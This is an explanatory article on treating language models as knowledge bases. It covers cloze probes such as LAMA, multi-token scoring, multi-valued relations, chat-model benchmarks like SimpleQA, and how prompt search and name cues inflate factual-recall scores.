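# Extracting factual knowledge from language models as explicit knowledge bases

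## What it means to treat a language model as a knowledge base

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or missing words. It can often complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", although nobody entered her birthplace into it. The answer comes from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine. Nobody can read a list of facts directly from the weights. Since 2019, researchers have tried to produce such a list by questioning models and examining their internal computations, and to write the results in the form that databases of facts already use.

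### Triples and knowledge bases

A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Marie Curie and Warsaw are entities, the particular people, places, works or things that facts are about. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types, and a set of triples (s, r, o) built from the two. They use "knowledge graph" as a synonym, and the entities can be pictured as points with labelled arrows between them. Most large knowledge bases also have a schema, a set of rules about which kinds of entity and relation they admit. A schema might require that the object of "born in" be a place. Schemas make exact answers possible, but people have to write and maintain them, which Safavi and Koutra give as a reason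 knowledge bases are often very incomplete.

An entity is distinct from its names. The literarybibliography.eu record *Marie Curie* lists five other forms of her name, including "M. Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", and "Curie" can also refer to her husband, Pierre. Wikidata, a public knowledge base that the Wikimedia Foundation has run since 2012, therefore gives each entity an identifier. Marie Curie is Q7186 whatever a text calls her, and the property "place of birth" is P19.

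Wikidata held more than 123 million entries in October 2026, and anyone can edit it. Once it contains the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), a user can list everything on record about Marie Curie (Q7186) or run a query that leaves one slot open. The query (Marie Curie, born in, X) returns Warsaw, and (X, born in, Warsaw) returns every person with that birthplace on record. If the object is wrong, an editor can replace it without changing the other statements. Each statement can also include references to its sources. According to Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014), a little over half of Wikidata's 43 million statements had a reference in August 2014.

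A bare triple leaves out context, such as the fact that Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Marie Curie was born (Nobel Prize website, questions and answers on *Marie Curie*). Wikidata therefore lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as the year for which a population figure holds, and keep conflicting claims from different sources side by side. Two other kinds of statement matter for the comparison with language models. An editor can record that a value is unknown (Vrandečić and Krötzsch give the day of Ambrose Bierce's death) or that there is no value at all (the countries that share a land border with Australia). Both differ from an empty slot, which means only that nobody has filled it in.

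### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A left-to-right model, such as those of the GPT family, estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these estimates:

$$p(w_1, \ldots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1)$$

To write an answer, a GPT model's software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Masked models, of which BERT is the standard example, are instead trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Given "Marie Curie was born in ___ in 1867", BERT can use the year as well as the name. A GPT model needs a sentence that ends with the answer.

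Both kinds return a probability for every token in their vocabulary. This probability measures how well the token fits one particular sentence, but people who extract facts often have to use it as a stand-in for the probability that a triple is true.

BERT and GPT share an architecture, the transformer, and later steps depend on knowing a few of its parts. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state, for which many researchers also use the term "residual stream". Each layer has two sublayers, attention and feed-forward, and each adds its output to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ, in slightly different notation, as

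$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Because the updates only ever add, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out, researchers can always split a hidden state into the contributions of the earlier sublayers. After the last layer L, the network rescales the hidden state (LN below), multiplies it by a matrix W that yields one score per token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

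$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(h_L))$$

The attention sublayer lets each position take in information from other positions, which can be on either side in BERT but only earlier in a GPT model. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that hidden states are therefore the only channel between components in different layers and positions. Given "Marie Curie was born in", a GPT model predicts the next word from the hidden state at "in". Anything the network has computed about Marie Curie at the position of her name can reach "in" only through attention.

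Weights stay fixed after training, while the network computes new hidden states for every input. Asking where a model holds Marie Curie's birthplace can mean asking which weights supply it or which hidden states carry it during a single prediction, and the two questions require different experiments.

### The proposal of 2019

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed querying a language model for facts instead of extracting them from text to fill a knowledge base. Instead of the query (Dante, born-in, X), the model receives the sentence "Dante was born in ___". Extraction normally requires a chain of programs that find the names in a document, work out which expressions refer to the same thing, link them to entries in the knowledge base, and identify the relations between them. Many of these programs need hand-labelled training data, and an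 error early in the chain can cause errors in later steps.

Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could correctly fill in the missing object of a sentence stating that fact. This working definition leaves open whether a model believes anything. They noted that the approach needs no schema or human annotation, lets users ask about any relation they can put into words, and can be extended by training on more text. On their test, LAMA, BERT performed about as well as a conventional extraction system, and they concluded that language models might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They cautioned, however, that BERT might have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to occur together, without understanding the sentences that state the facts.

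### The reply: "as" or "for"

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, argued that a language model cannot serve as a knowledge base but can help maintain one. They took most of their examples from Alan Turing's life and tested them on GPT-3, then one of the largest models.

Their main complaint was that nobody can list the facts a model contains or look up whether a given fact is among them. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing was born in" with "London" at 83% confidence, but this is a strong prediction, not a stored entry. In other cases, confidence was a poor guide to the truth. For the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is a citizen of France and the United States, the model gave France 67%, Canada 26%, and the United States a very low score. Wikidata listed only his French citizenship, which was incomplete but not false. The difficulty is worse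 for relations with many objects. Wikidata had all 73 Turing Award winners at the time, whereas the model's ranked answers mixed real winners with other people, with no clear point at which to cut off the list.

A language model has no entity identifiers. GPT-3 continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", but also with "computer" and "code", which relate to other things named after him, such as the Turing machine. Wikidata gives Turing and the Turing machine separate identifiers, so facts about one don't get mixed with facts about the other.

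A language model's answers also lack provenance, so an editor cannot trace a mistake to a document. Asked to complete a sentence about the town where Turing died, GPT-3 produced "Warrington"; he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues found a plausible source of the error in reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent, London, near his birthplace, but they could not confirm it. Nor can an editor simply overwrite the answer, because the model does not store each fact in a separate entry. Methods for editing facts inside a model exist, but in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) judged that they still failed both to change only the intended fact and to make the change hold across rewordings.

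The last gap between language models and knowledge bases concerns questions that have no answer. Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata records this explicitly as (Alan Turing, spouse, no value). GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21% probability. When prompted for the first woman on the moon, it output the names of astronauts who never landed there. A model that spreads probability over its whole vocabulary always has a top-ranked token, even when the question has no answer.

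These examples come from a single model from October 2021, and a newer one may get them all right. Some of the objections would still hold, because even a more accurate model has no table of contents and no references attached to its weights. The objection about missing answers applies less to later models, which developers have trained to write "I don't know" or "he never married". Such replies are useful, but they are also generated text and need checking like any other.

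Razniewski and colleagues saw breadth as the one clear advantage of language models. Large knowledge bases lack relations such as "worked with colleague", yet GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues when prompted. They recommended using a model as a second opinion. If someone proposes to add (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award), a program can check whether a language model gives the claim a high probability, and reject it if not. But this rule can also reject true claims, as it would have done with LeCun's American citizenship in their own example. The check is also only partly independent, since language models and many knowledge bases both draw on Wikipedia.

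### Why people extract facts, and what access they need

Researchers kept trying to write out facts from language models after the critique, partly because replacing Wikidata was never the only aim. Some want to see what a model learned in training, what it gets wrong and which subjects it covers thinly. Others want to compare models by asking each the same questions. Still others do want a knowledge base, and hope to build one without hand-labelled data and extraction software. What counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A false triple is a defect in a knowledge base that people will consult, but it is a finding for someone inspecting the model, provided that the model gives that answer with some regularity.

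Which extraction methods someone can use also depends on how much of the model they can access. Youssef and colleagues sort existing methods by whether they change the input, the output or the model itself, and these categories correspond roughly to three levels of access.

| Access | What the researcher can see | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | The words the model writes | Asking questions with known answers; comparing answers across wordings; building a knowledge graph by repeated queries |
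| Token probabilities | Also the probability of candidate tokens | Ranking candidates for a blank; limiting them to one type, such as countries; dropping answers below a confidence threshold |
| Weights and hidden states | Also the internal computation | Locating a fact in particular layers; reading facts from hidden states; searching for better prompts with gradients; further training |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Merging duplicate names and judging accuracy happen after the model has answered, so they require only its text. A researcher who sees only text can also estimate some of what the second level offers by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though this is slower. The levels do not always match the survey's categories. For example, AutoPrompt changes only the input, by adding words to a question, but it requires the model's weights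 because it chooses those words by gradient search.

Limited access to models has shaped this research from the start. Petroni and colleagues left the large version of GPT-2 out of their comparison, partly because it was not public. When a commercial model is available only through a company's interface, outside researchers can question it at length but cannot trace a fact through its layers. For that they have to use another model whose weights are available, and their findings may not apply to the commercial one.

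## Testing a model on facts already known

A researcher can test whether a model supplies a fact by hiding the object of a triple from an existing knowledge base and checking what the model puts in its place. Researchers call this kind of test input a probe, or a cloze probe if it is a sentence with a blank. Petroni and colleagues released a set of cloze probes called LAMA (Language Model Analysis) with their 2019 proposal. Later tests keep LAMA's basic design but change the parts that limited it.

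### The LAMA procedure

One of LAMA's facts is that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. Testing a model on it takes six steps.

1. Choose triples. Petroni and colleagues took most of theirs from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples that software had matched to sentences in Wikipedia. They used 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. A smaller collection, Google-RE, supplied places of birth, dates of birth and places of death.
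2. Write one template per relation. For place of birth, it is "[S] was born in [O]".
3. Keep only triples whose object is a single token, as "Florence" is. Longer answers need extra settings for generating several tokens, and Petroni and colleagues worried that these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.
4. Insert the subject and mask the object: "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___".
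5. Rank the vocabulary by the probability that the model gives each token in the blank. A larger vocabulary makes the top rank harder to reach, so every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all of them shared.
6. Compute precision@1, the share of probes on which the top-ranked token is the expected object.

The researchers averaged within each relation first and then across relations, so that relations with many facts would not dominate. With R as the set of relations and F_r as the facts for relation r, the score is

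$$P@1 = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|F_r|} \sum_{(s,r,o) \in F_r} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}(o) = 1]$$

BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models compared, ranked Rome just ahead of Florence for Conti, so it scored zero on this probe. The top answer must also match the expected one exactly. BERT-large was marked wrong for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" rather than "dog", its third choice, and for preferring "Labour" to "Labor", the spelling used by the Australian politician Gordon Scholes's party.

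LAMA also includes common-sense statements from the ConceptNet database and 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Petroni and colleagues rewrote the questions by hand, turning "Who developed the theory of relativity?" into "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

### BERT's scores in 2019

The table gives precision@1 in percent.

| Source | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent objects | Conventional system |
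|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (3 relations) | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| T-REx (41 relations) | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet (16 relations) | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | – |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | – | 37.5 |

The "most frequent objects" baseline ignores the subject and always answers with the relation's most common object in the test data. For Google-RE and T-REx, the conventional system was a program that extracts triples from text. The researchers made the test easier for it by supplying sentences known to state the test facts. They also counted its answer as correct if it found the right object in the sentence, even when it had attached that object to the wrong subject. Without this leniency in scoring, it scored 6.1% on T-REx. For SQuAD, the comparison was with DrQA, which searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds.

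BERT-large therefore nearly matched an extraction program that had unusual advantages, but two-thirds of its first answers on T-REx were wrong, and a rule that ignores the subject scored only ten points lower. Its accuracy also varied widely between relations. BERT-large reached 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as capitals, though LAMA has only two of these. It scored 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects, and 1.4% on dates of birth. The correct object was among its top ten tokens for about 60% of the T-REx facts, so the model often ranked the right answer high but not first.

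Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound, because a different template might have drawn out more facts. But lucky guesses inflate scores, and later researchers developed separate checks for wording and guessing.

### Answers longer than one token

Restricting answers to one token excludes most names, and which ones it excludes depends on the model. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) note in *BEAR* that one version of BERT keeps "Togo" whole while another splits it into "To" and "go". RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, splits 88% of the names of UN member states. A tester using RoBERTa's base version would have to discard an average of 63% of the facts in each LAMA relation. The remaining names are also unusually common. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) note in *KAMEL* that the answers to LAMA's geographical probes are often countries or large cities, and seldom villages.

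One way to test answers longer than one token is to give the prompt a blank for each token. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) uses this method because "Hamburg" is one token in its model's vocabulary but the French "Hambourg" is two. It scores each candidate answer by the average log-probability of its tokens.

Wiland and colleagues instead insert every candidate into the template and compare whole sentences. For Uganda, the model scores "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan in place of Kampala. The candidate in the highest-scoring sentence is the model's answer. For a left-to-right model, the score is the sentence's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

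A masked model does not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so BEAR computes a substitute score by masking one token at a time and adding up the results. With each token, it must also mask the later tokens of the same word. Otherwise the model could guess the beginning of a long name from its end, and the name would score too high.

### How length and frequency affect the ranking

An example shows why the choice between a sum and an average matters. Alan Turing was born in London and died in Wilmslow. In this example, "London" is one token and "Wilmslow" is three ("Wil", "ms" and "low"). The table shows illustrative probabilities that a model might give each token after the words before it.

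| Sentence | Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing was born in ___ | London | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| | Wilmslow | 0.01, 0.50, 0.95 | −5.35 | −1.78 |
| Alan Turing died in ___ | London | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| | Wilmslow | 0.04, 0.50, 0.95 | −3.96 | −1.32 |

The mean puts Wilmslow first in both sentences, although the model gives it about a twentieth of London's probability as a birthplace. After "Wil", few continuations are plausible, so the other two tokens have high probabilities and raise the average. Wiland and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing "souvenir", which BERT splits into three tokens, with "gift", which is a single token. In their tests, averaging generally gave lower accuracy, and they recommend the sum.

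The sum puts London first in both sentences, which is right for Turing's birth and wrong for his death. This is partly because London has fewer tokens, and each further token can lower the sum but never raise it, but mostly because London appears more often in text. Suppose the same model gives London a probability of 0.08 and Wilmslow 0.00002 after "A man died in". Turing's name then makes London 1.25 times as probable and Wilmslow 950 times as probable (0.019 against 0.00002). The model has clearly linked Turing to Wilmslow, but the link is too weak to outweigh London's frequency. Ranking answers by this increase would correct the place of death. But if Wilmslow were equally improbable after "A man was born in", the same ranking would also wrongly make it his birthplace.

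Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on LAMA when the correct object appeared more often in its training text, but not when the subject did. This is consistent with common names having an advantage as answers. In BEAR, each possible object of a relation is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always preferring a common one.

BEAR is a multiple-choice test of 7,731 facts across 60 relations, usually with up to 25 options per question. The facts are about subjects and objects with well-visited Wikipedia pages. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models on it. The best, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.9%, while BERT-large scored 19.9% and random guessing would score 4.7%. At similar sizes, masked models did slightly better than left-to-right ones. A model that picks Kampala from a list of capitals when asked about Uganda might not write "Kampala" without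 the list.

### Relations with several correct objects

BEAR avoids relations in which a subject has several correct objects, and LAMA handles them badly. Wiland and colleagues cite the probe "Germany shares a border with ___", for which the expected answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" counts as an error. To prevent such errors, Petroni and colleagues describe removing the other correct objects from the ranking before scoring, but this only works for objects in their data. Testing one object at a time also cannot show whether a model would name all of Germany's neighbours and no other country.

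Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, used BERT-large to rank candidate objects, then applied a separate rule to decide which to keep. They tested this on seven relations, including the neighbours of countries and the instruments of musicians, with about 200 subjects for each. They scored the final lists by precision (the share of kept objects that are correct), recall (the share of correct objects that the rule kept) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

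| Rule for keeping objects | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| A fixed number from the top of the ranking | 49.5 |
| Every object above a probability threshold | 47.4 |
| As many as the model predicts when asked for a count | 35.1 |
| Top objects until their probabilities add up to a limit | 34.4 |
| Every object the model confirms in a yes-or-no question | 8.0 |

Asking BERT about its own candidates worked poorly. Its predicted counts were almost always above ten, which was too high for most subjects. In the yes-or-no check, BERT gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for nearly every candidate, true or false, so the check removed very few.

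The rankings were also faulty. Even with the best possible cut-off for each list, F1 would have averaged only 61.3%, because about 27% of the correct objects ranked too low to keep and a further 28% were missing from the candidates. Someone building a knowledge base from these lists would have had to leave out true triples or include false ones.

Left-to-right models can write out the whole list of answers. LAMA included two early models of this kind, although they can't see the words that follow the blank in some of its sentences, such as "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position". KAMEL uses questions instead, each preceded by up to ten solved examples of the same relation that show the expected format. The reference answer for the languages Natalie Portman speaks is English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that writes "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has a precision of 75%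 (three of four) and a recall of 60% (three of five), which gives an F1 of 67%. Kalo and Fichtel also accept alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States of America. This raised the best model's score from 16.1% to 17.6%, so some answers that exact matching counted as wrong differed from the reference only in naming.

That model was OPT-13b, with 13 billion parameters. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, it scored 52.9% on LAMA's facts and 24.0% on KAMEL's. KAMEL samples its facts at random and includes names of any length, so many of its questions are about small municipalities and little-known people. When asked for a year of birth, OPT-13b nearly always gave a valid year, but it was off by 59 years on average. Its F1 fell below 5% on questions with three or more answers, but the solved examples often had only one answer each, which may have led the model to stop early.

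### Questions for chat models

Chat models are trained to answer questions in full sentences, and tests for them use ordinary questions, without multiple-choice options or blanks to fill in. The 2023 dataset PopQA contains questions generated from Wikidata triples. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 questions that people wrote to have one clear answer each. Another language model grades the responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because exact matching would reject a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

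For its SimpleQA benchmark, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of several GPT-4 models had failed, as The Decoder (2024) explained in a correction to its report. A model that gets half of these wrong may still answer most everyday questions correctly, so its score should not be read as the share of all facts it knows.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, mostly by removing those that shared a source, resembled one another, relied on websites that restrict use by AI companies, or covered overrepresented topics and answer types. They also dropped questions on which sources disagreed, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. At several stages they kept the questions that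 were hardest for leading models, so the new set is also deliberately difficult.

With search tools, models answer almost all of the questions, so Haas and colleagues tested them without any. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with a score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. The score is again called F1, but here it combines the share a of all questions answered correctly with the share b of attempted questions answered correctly:

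$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions. It was right on 54.1% of those, about the same rate as GPT-5, but on 19.2% of the whole set, which gave it a score of 28.3. The result does not show how many of the unattempted questions it could have answered. OpenAI had earlier reported a similar pattern in *Introducing SimpleQA*. Its o1-mini and o1-preview models, which spend more time reasoning, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that they may use the extra reasoning to recognise what they do not know.

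Differences in models' willingness to guess still complicate comparisons. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty and retired the scores measured without this instruction. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead of F1, so its newer figures are not comparable with those of Haas and colleagues. For knowledge extraction, forced guessing yields answers that a cautious model would withhold, but also more false triples.

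Models have improved since September 2025, at least on a test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores answers to 6,000 questions on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in an early edition, 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in early 2026 with 33. Scores on any published test can also rise because the questions have entered the training data. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

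### Facts that testers do not ask about

Each of these scores is the share of a list of facts that a model gets right, and each list reflects how its makers found the facts. SimpleQA has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, and Haas and colleagues suspect that many of its near-duplicates came from the same question writers, whose incentives encouraged repetition. In KAMEL, OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals with a breed in Wikidata are racehorses, and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests parametric knowledge with questions on topics that many users ask about, and Wikipedia has to support every answer. These questions are relevant and easy to check, but they leave out facts that few people ask about or that Wikipedia lacks.

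Judging a model's knowledge by facts already known is a form of availability bias, the tendency to judge a whole by the most readily available cases. Testing another million Wikidata triples would only give a more precise score for the relations in Wikidata, and no information about relations it lacks, such as who worked with whom. Testers who start from true triples about real people also never ask about people the model has made up. Finding such material requires basing new questions on the model's own answers, as researchers later did in open-ended crawls.

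## Choosing the wording and ruling out guesses

A wrong answer to one probe does not show that the model lacks the fact. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues found that BERT ranks Intel first for "DirectX is developed by ___" but ranks Microsoft, the correct answer, first for "DirectX is created by ___". The training text may have stated a fact in words unlike the tester's template, so a single template gives only a lower bound on the facts the model contains, and better wording should raise it. But a model can also guess the right answer, and some ways of improving the wording mostly improve the guessing.

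### Searching for better prompts

BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, got none of 966 facts right with LAMA's citizenship template, "[S] is ___ citizen", according to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. The sentence calls for an adjective, and BERT filled in "Danish" for Jens Evensen, but the expected answer was a country, "Norway".

Jiang and colleagues collected alternative templates in two ways. The first method finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and keeps the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[S] was born in [O]". When the words that express the relation are not between the two names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", it parses the sentence to find the words that connect the names. The second method translates an existing template into German and back and keeps the most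 probable results. They then scored every template on Wikidata triples that do not occur in LAMA, chose the best for each relation, and called the collection LPAQA.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy by 23 points, and replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised it by 60 points. Over all relations, the best single templates raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates raised it to 39.6%. At least one template produced the right object for 52.6% of the facts, but with about forty attempts at each fact, a few of these successes must be luck.

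Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt be a sentence. Their program puts five or seven tokens between the subject and the blank, and chooses them using up to 1,000 known triples per relation:

1. Fill the positions with placeholder tokens.
2. For one position, compute the gradient g, which gives the direction in which a small change to that position's vector would most raise the log-probability of the correct objects.
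3. Score every token w in the vocabulary by the product $e_w^{\top} g$, where $e_w$ is the token's vector. The score estimates how much the token would help.
4. Run the model with each of the highest-scoring tokens and keep the one that makes the correct objects most probable.
5. Repeat for many rounds, then take the prompt that does best on triples held back from the search.

Zhong and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens. A token enters BERT-base as a vector of 768 numbers, and their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts such vectors directly. In its most accurate version it starts from the vectors of the words in LAMA's own template. It leaves the model's weights alone and minimises

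$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

where D_r is the set of training pairs for relation r, and t_r(s) is the prompt with subject s inserted. The finished vectors need not match any word.

The table shows the precision@1, in percent, that Zhong and colleagues measured for BERT-base on the same 34,039 T-REx facts, using one prompt per relation.

| Method | Prompt for citizenship | Citizenship | All 41 relations |
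|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, written by hand | [S] is ___ citizen | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| LPAQA | [S] is a citizen of ___ | 41.5 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | [S] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___ | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | [S] (vector) ___ (vector) | 47.1 | 48.6 |

Shin and colleagues reported 42.9% for their five-token prompts and 43.3% with seven tokens. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the small difference comes from the vocabulary used for ranking. More elaborate searching did not help everywhere, since on capitals the handwritten templates scored 68.0% and OptiPrompt scored 59.6%.

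### What a trained prompt can pick up

LPAQA, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt all use known triples of the relation they will later test. Zhong and colleagues found that these training triples can help predict the test answers even when the test facts are excluded, because some objects are much more common than others in Wikidata. French is the object in 60% of the native-language facts, and Antarctica in 72% of the facts about continents. The methods' developers had excluded the test facts and assumed that this was enough, since Dante's birthplace should reveal nothing about John Donne's.

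They fitted two simple programs to AutoPrompt's training triples without using a language model. The first, which always gives a relation's most common object, scored 17.3% on LAMA, and the second, which also uses the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. The second reached 62.0% on manufacturers, since a product's name can include its manufacturer's, as in "Chevrolet Impala", and 59.6% on memberships, partly because organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

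To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained them on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which contains no facts. OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the answers right with this network, compared with 50.8% with the pretrained BERT-base on the same test. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common object for their relation.

AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but this does not rule out guessing. With the real BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common object more than 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, but the rule still allowed words closely associated with an answer. The prompt for "position held" contains "consecrated" and yields "bishop" for every subject in the test, so AutoPrompt's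 27.2% on this relation is the share of subjects for whom "bishop" is the correct answer. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, and suggested balancing the training data.

To test how much of the improvement was real, Zhong and colleagues divided facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if the name-based program, or a BERT with randomised weights or word vectors, could learn to predict it from the training triples, and hard otherwise.

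| Method | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, written by hand | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gains 27 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts but only two on hard ones. OptiPrompt gains 34 on easy facts and nine on hard ones, so it probably brings out some facts that other prompts miss. The split between easy and hard is imperfect, because BERT may well store some of the easy facts and a better program might predict some of the hard ones. The hard set also penalises prompts that overuse the common answer. For example, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

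Another check on guessing is to compute accuracy separately for each object and then average the results, as Jiang and colleagues did, so that French counts no more than any other language. Always giving the most common object scores 22.0% by the usual method and 2.2% by this one. BERT-base scored 22.8% by this method, far above the constant guess, with both the handwritten templates and the best single templates from LPAQA. The LPAQA templates therefore lost the three-point advantage they had by the usual method.

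### Answers that come from the template

Youssef and colleagues recommend prompts that people can read, partly because they are easier to trust. But a readable template can also fit the answers without expressing the relation being tested. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of work location, where LPAQA's "[S] was born in ___" scored 40.3% and LAMA's "[S] used to work in ___" scored 11.0%. For citizenship, "[S] returned to ___" scored 43.6%.

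Cao and colleagues tested how much the template alone determines the answer by hiding the subject as well as the object, as in "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT-large's answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. Templates scored higher when their answers without a subject were closer to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA.

They also built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes each object of a relation the correct answer equally often. BERT-large's precision@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. The five most frequent correct objects cover 8% of the facts in WIKI-UNI, on average. BERT still gave much the same answers as on LAMA, and its five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions, nearly as large a share as on LAMA.

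Cao and colleagues concluded from this that earlier scores mainly measured how well the templates fitted the dataset, but their figures support a weaker claim. Always giving the same answer would score 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, about a tenth of BERT's score, so the subject clearly affected BERT's answers. Part of the fall may also have come from balancing the answers, which brings in rarer objects that BERT may know less about. Still, the subject can affect an answer without BERT recalling any fact, because the subject's name carries information.

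### Names, negation and planted words

A model may guess a correct answer from a person's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French only for Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French. It answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

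Poerner and colleagues used two filters to remove facts that can be guessed from a name. The first deletes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". It removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applies to people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. BERT completes the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", with "city" or "country" in place of "language" where needed, once for the first name and once for the surname. The filter deletes the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for either name. The remaining facts form LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names").

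BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. To test whether the remaining facts were harder, Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's written name with a vector learned from Wikipedia. Without access to the spelling, BERT's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so most of the original drop came from removing answers it could guess from the names. On the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base with handwritten templates (21.8%) did worse than always guessing the same answer for each relation (23.8%). OptiPrompt reached 38.4%, though it had also learned the common answers.

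This kind of filter removes every fact that a name-based guess would get right, whether or not the model guessed. BERT may have known that Jean Marais spoke French, for example, rather than guessed it from his name. Someone building a knowledge base should therefore mark such triples as weakly supported instead of deleting them.

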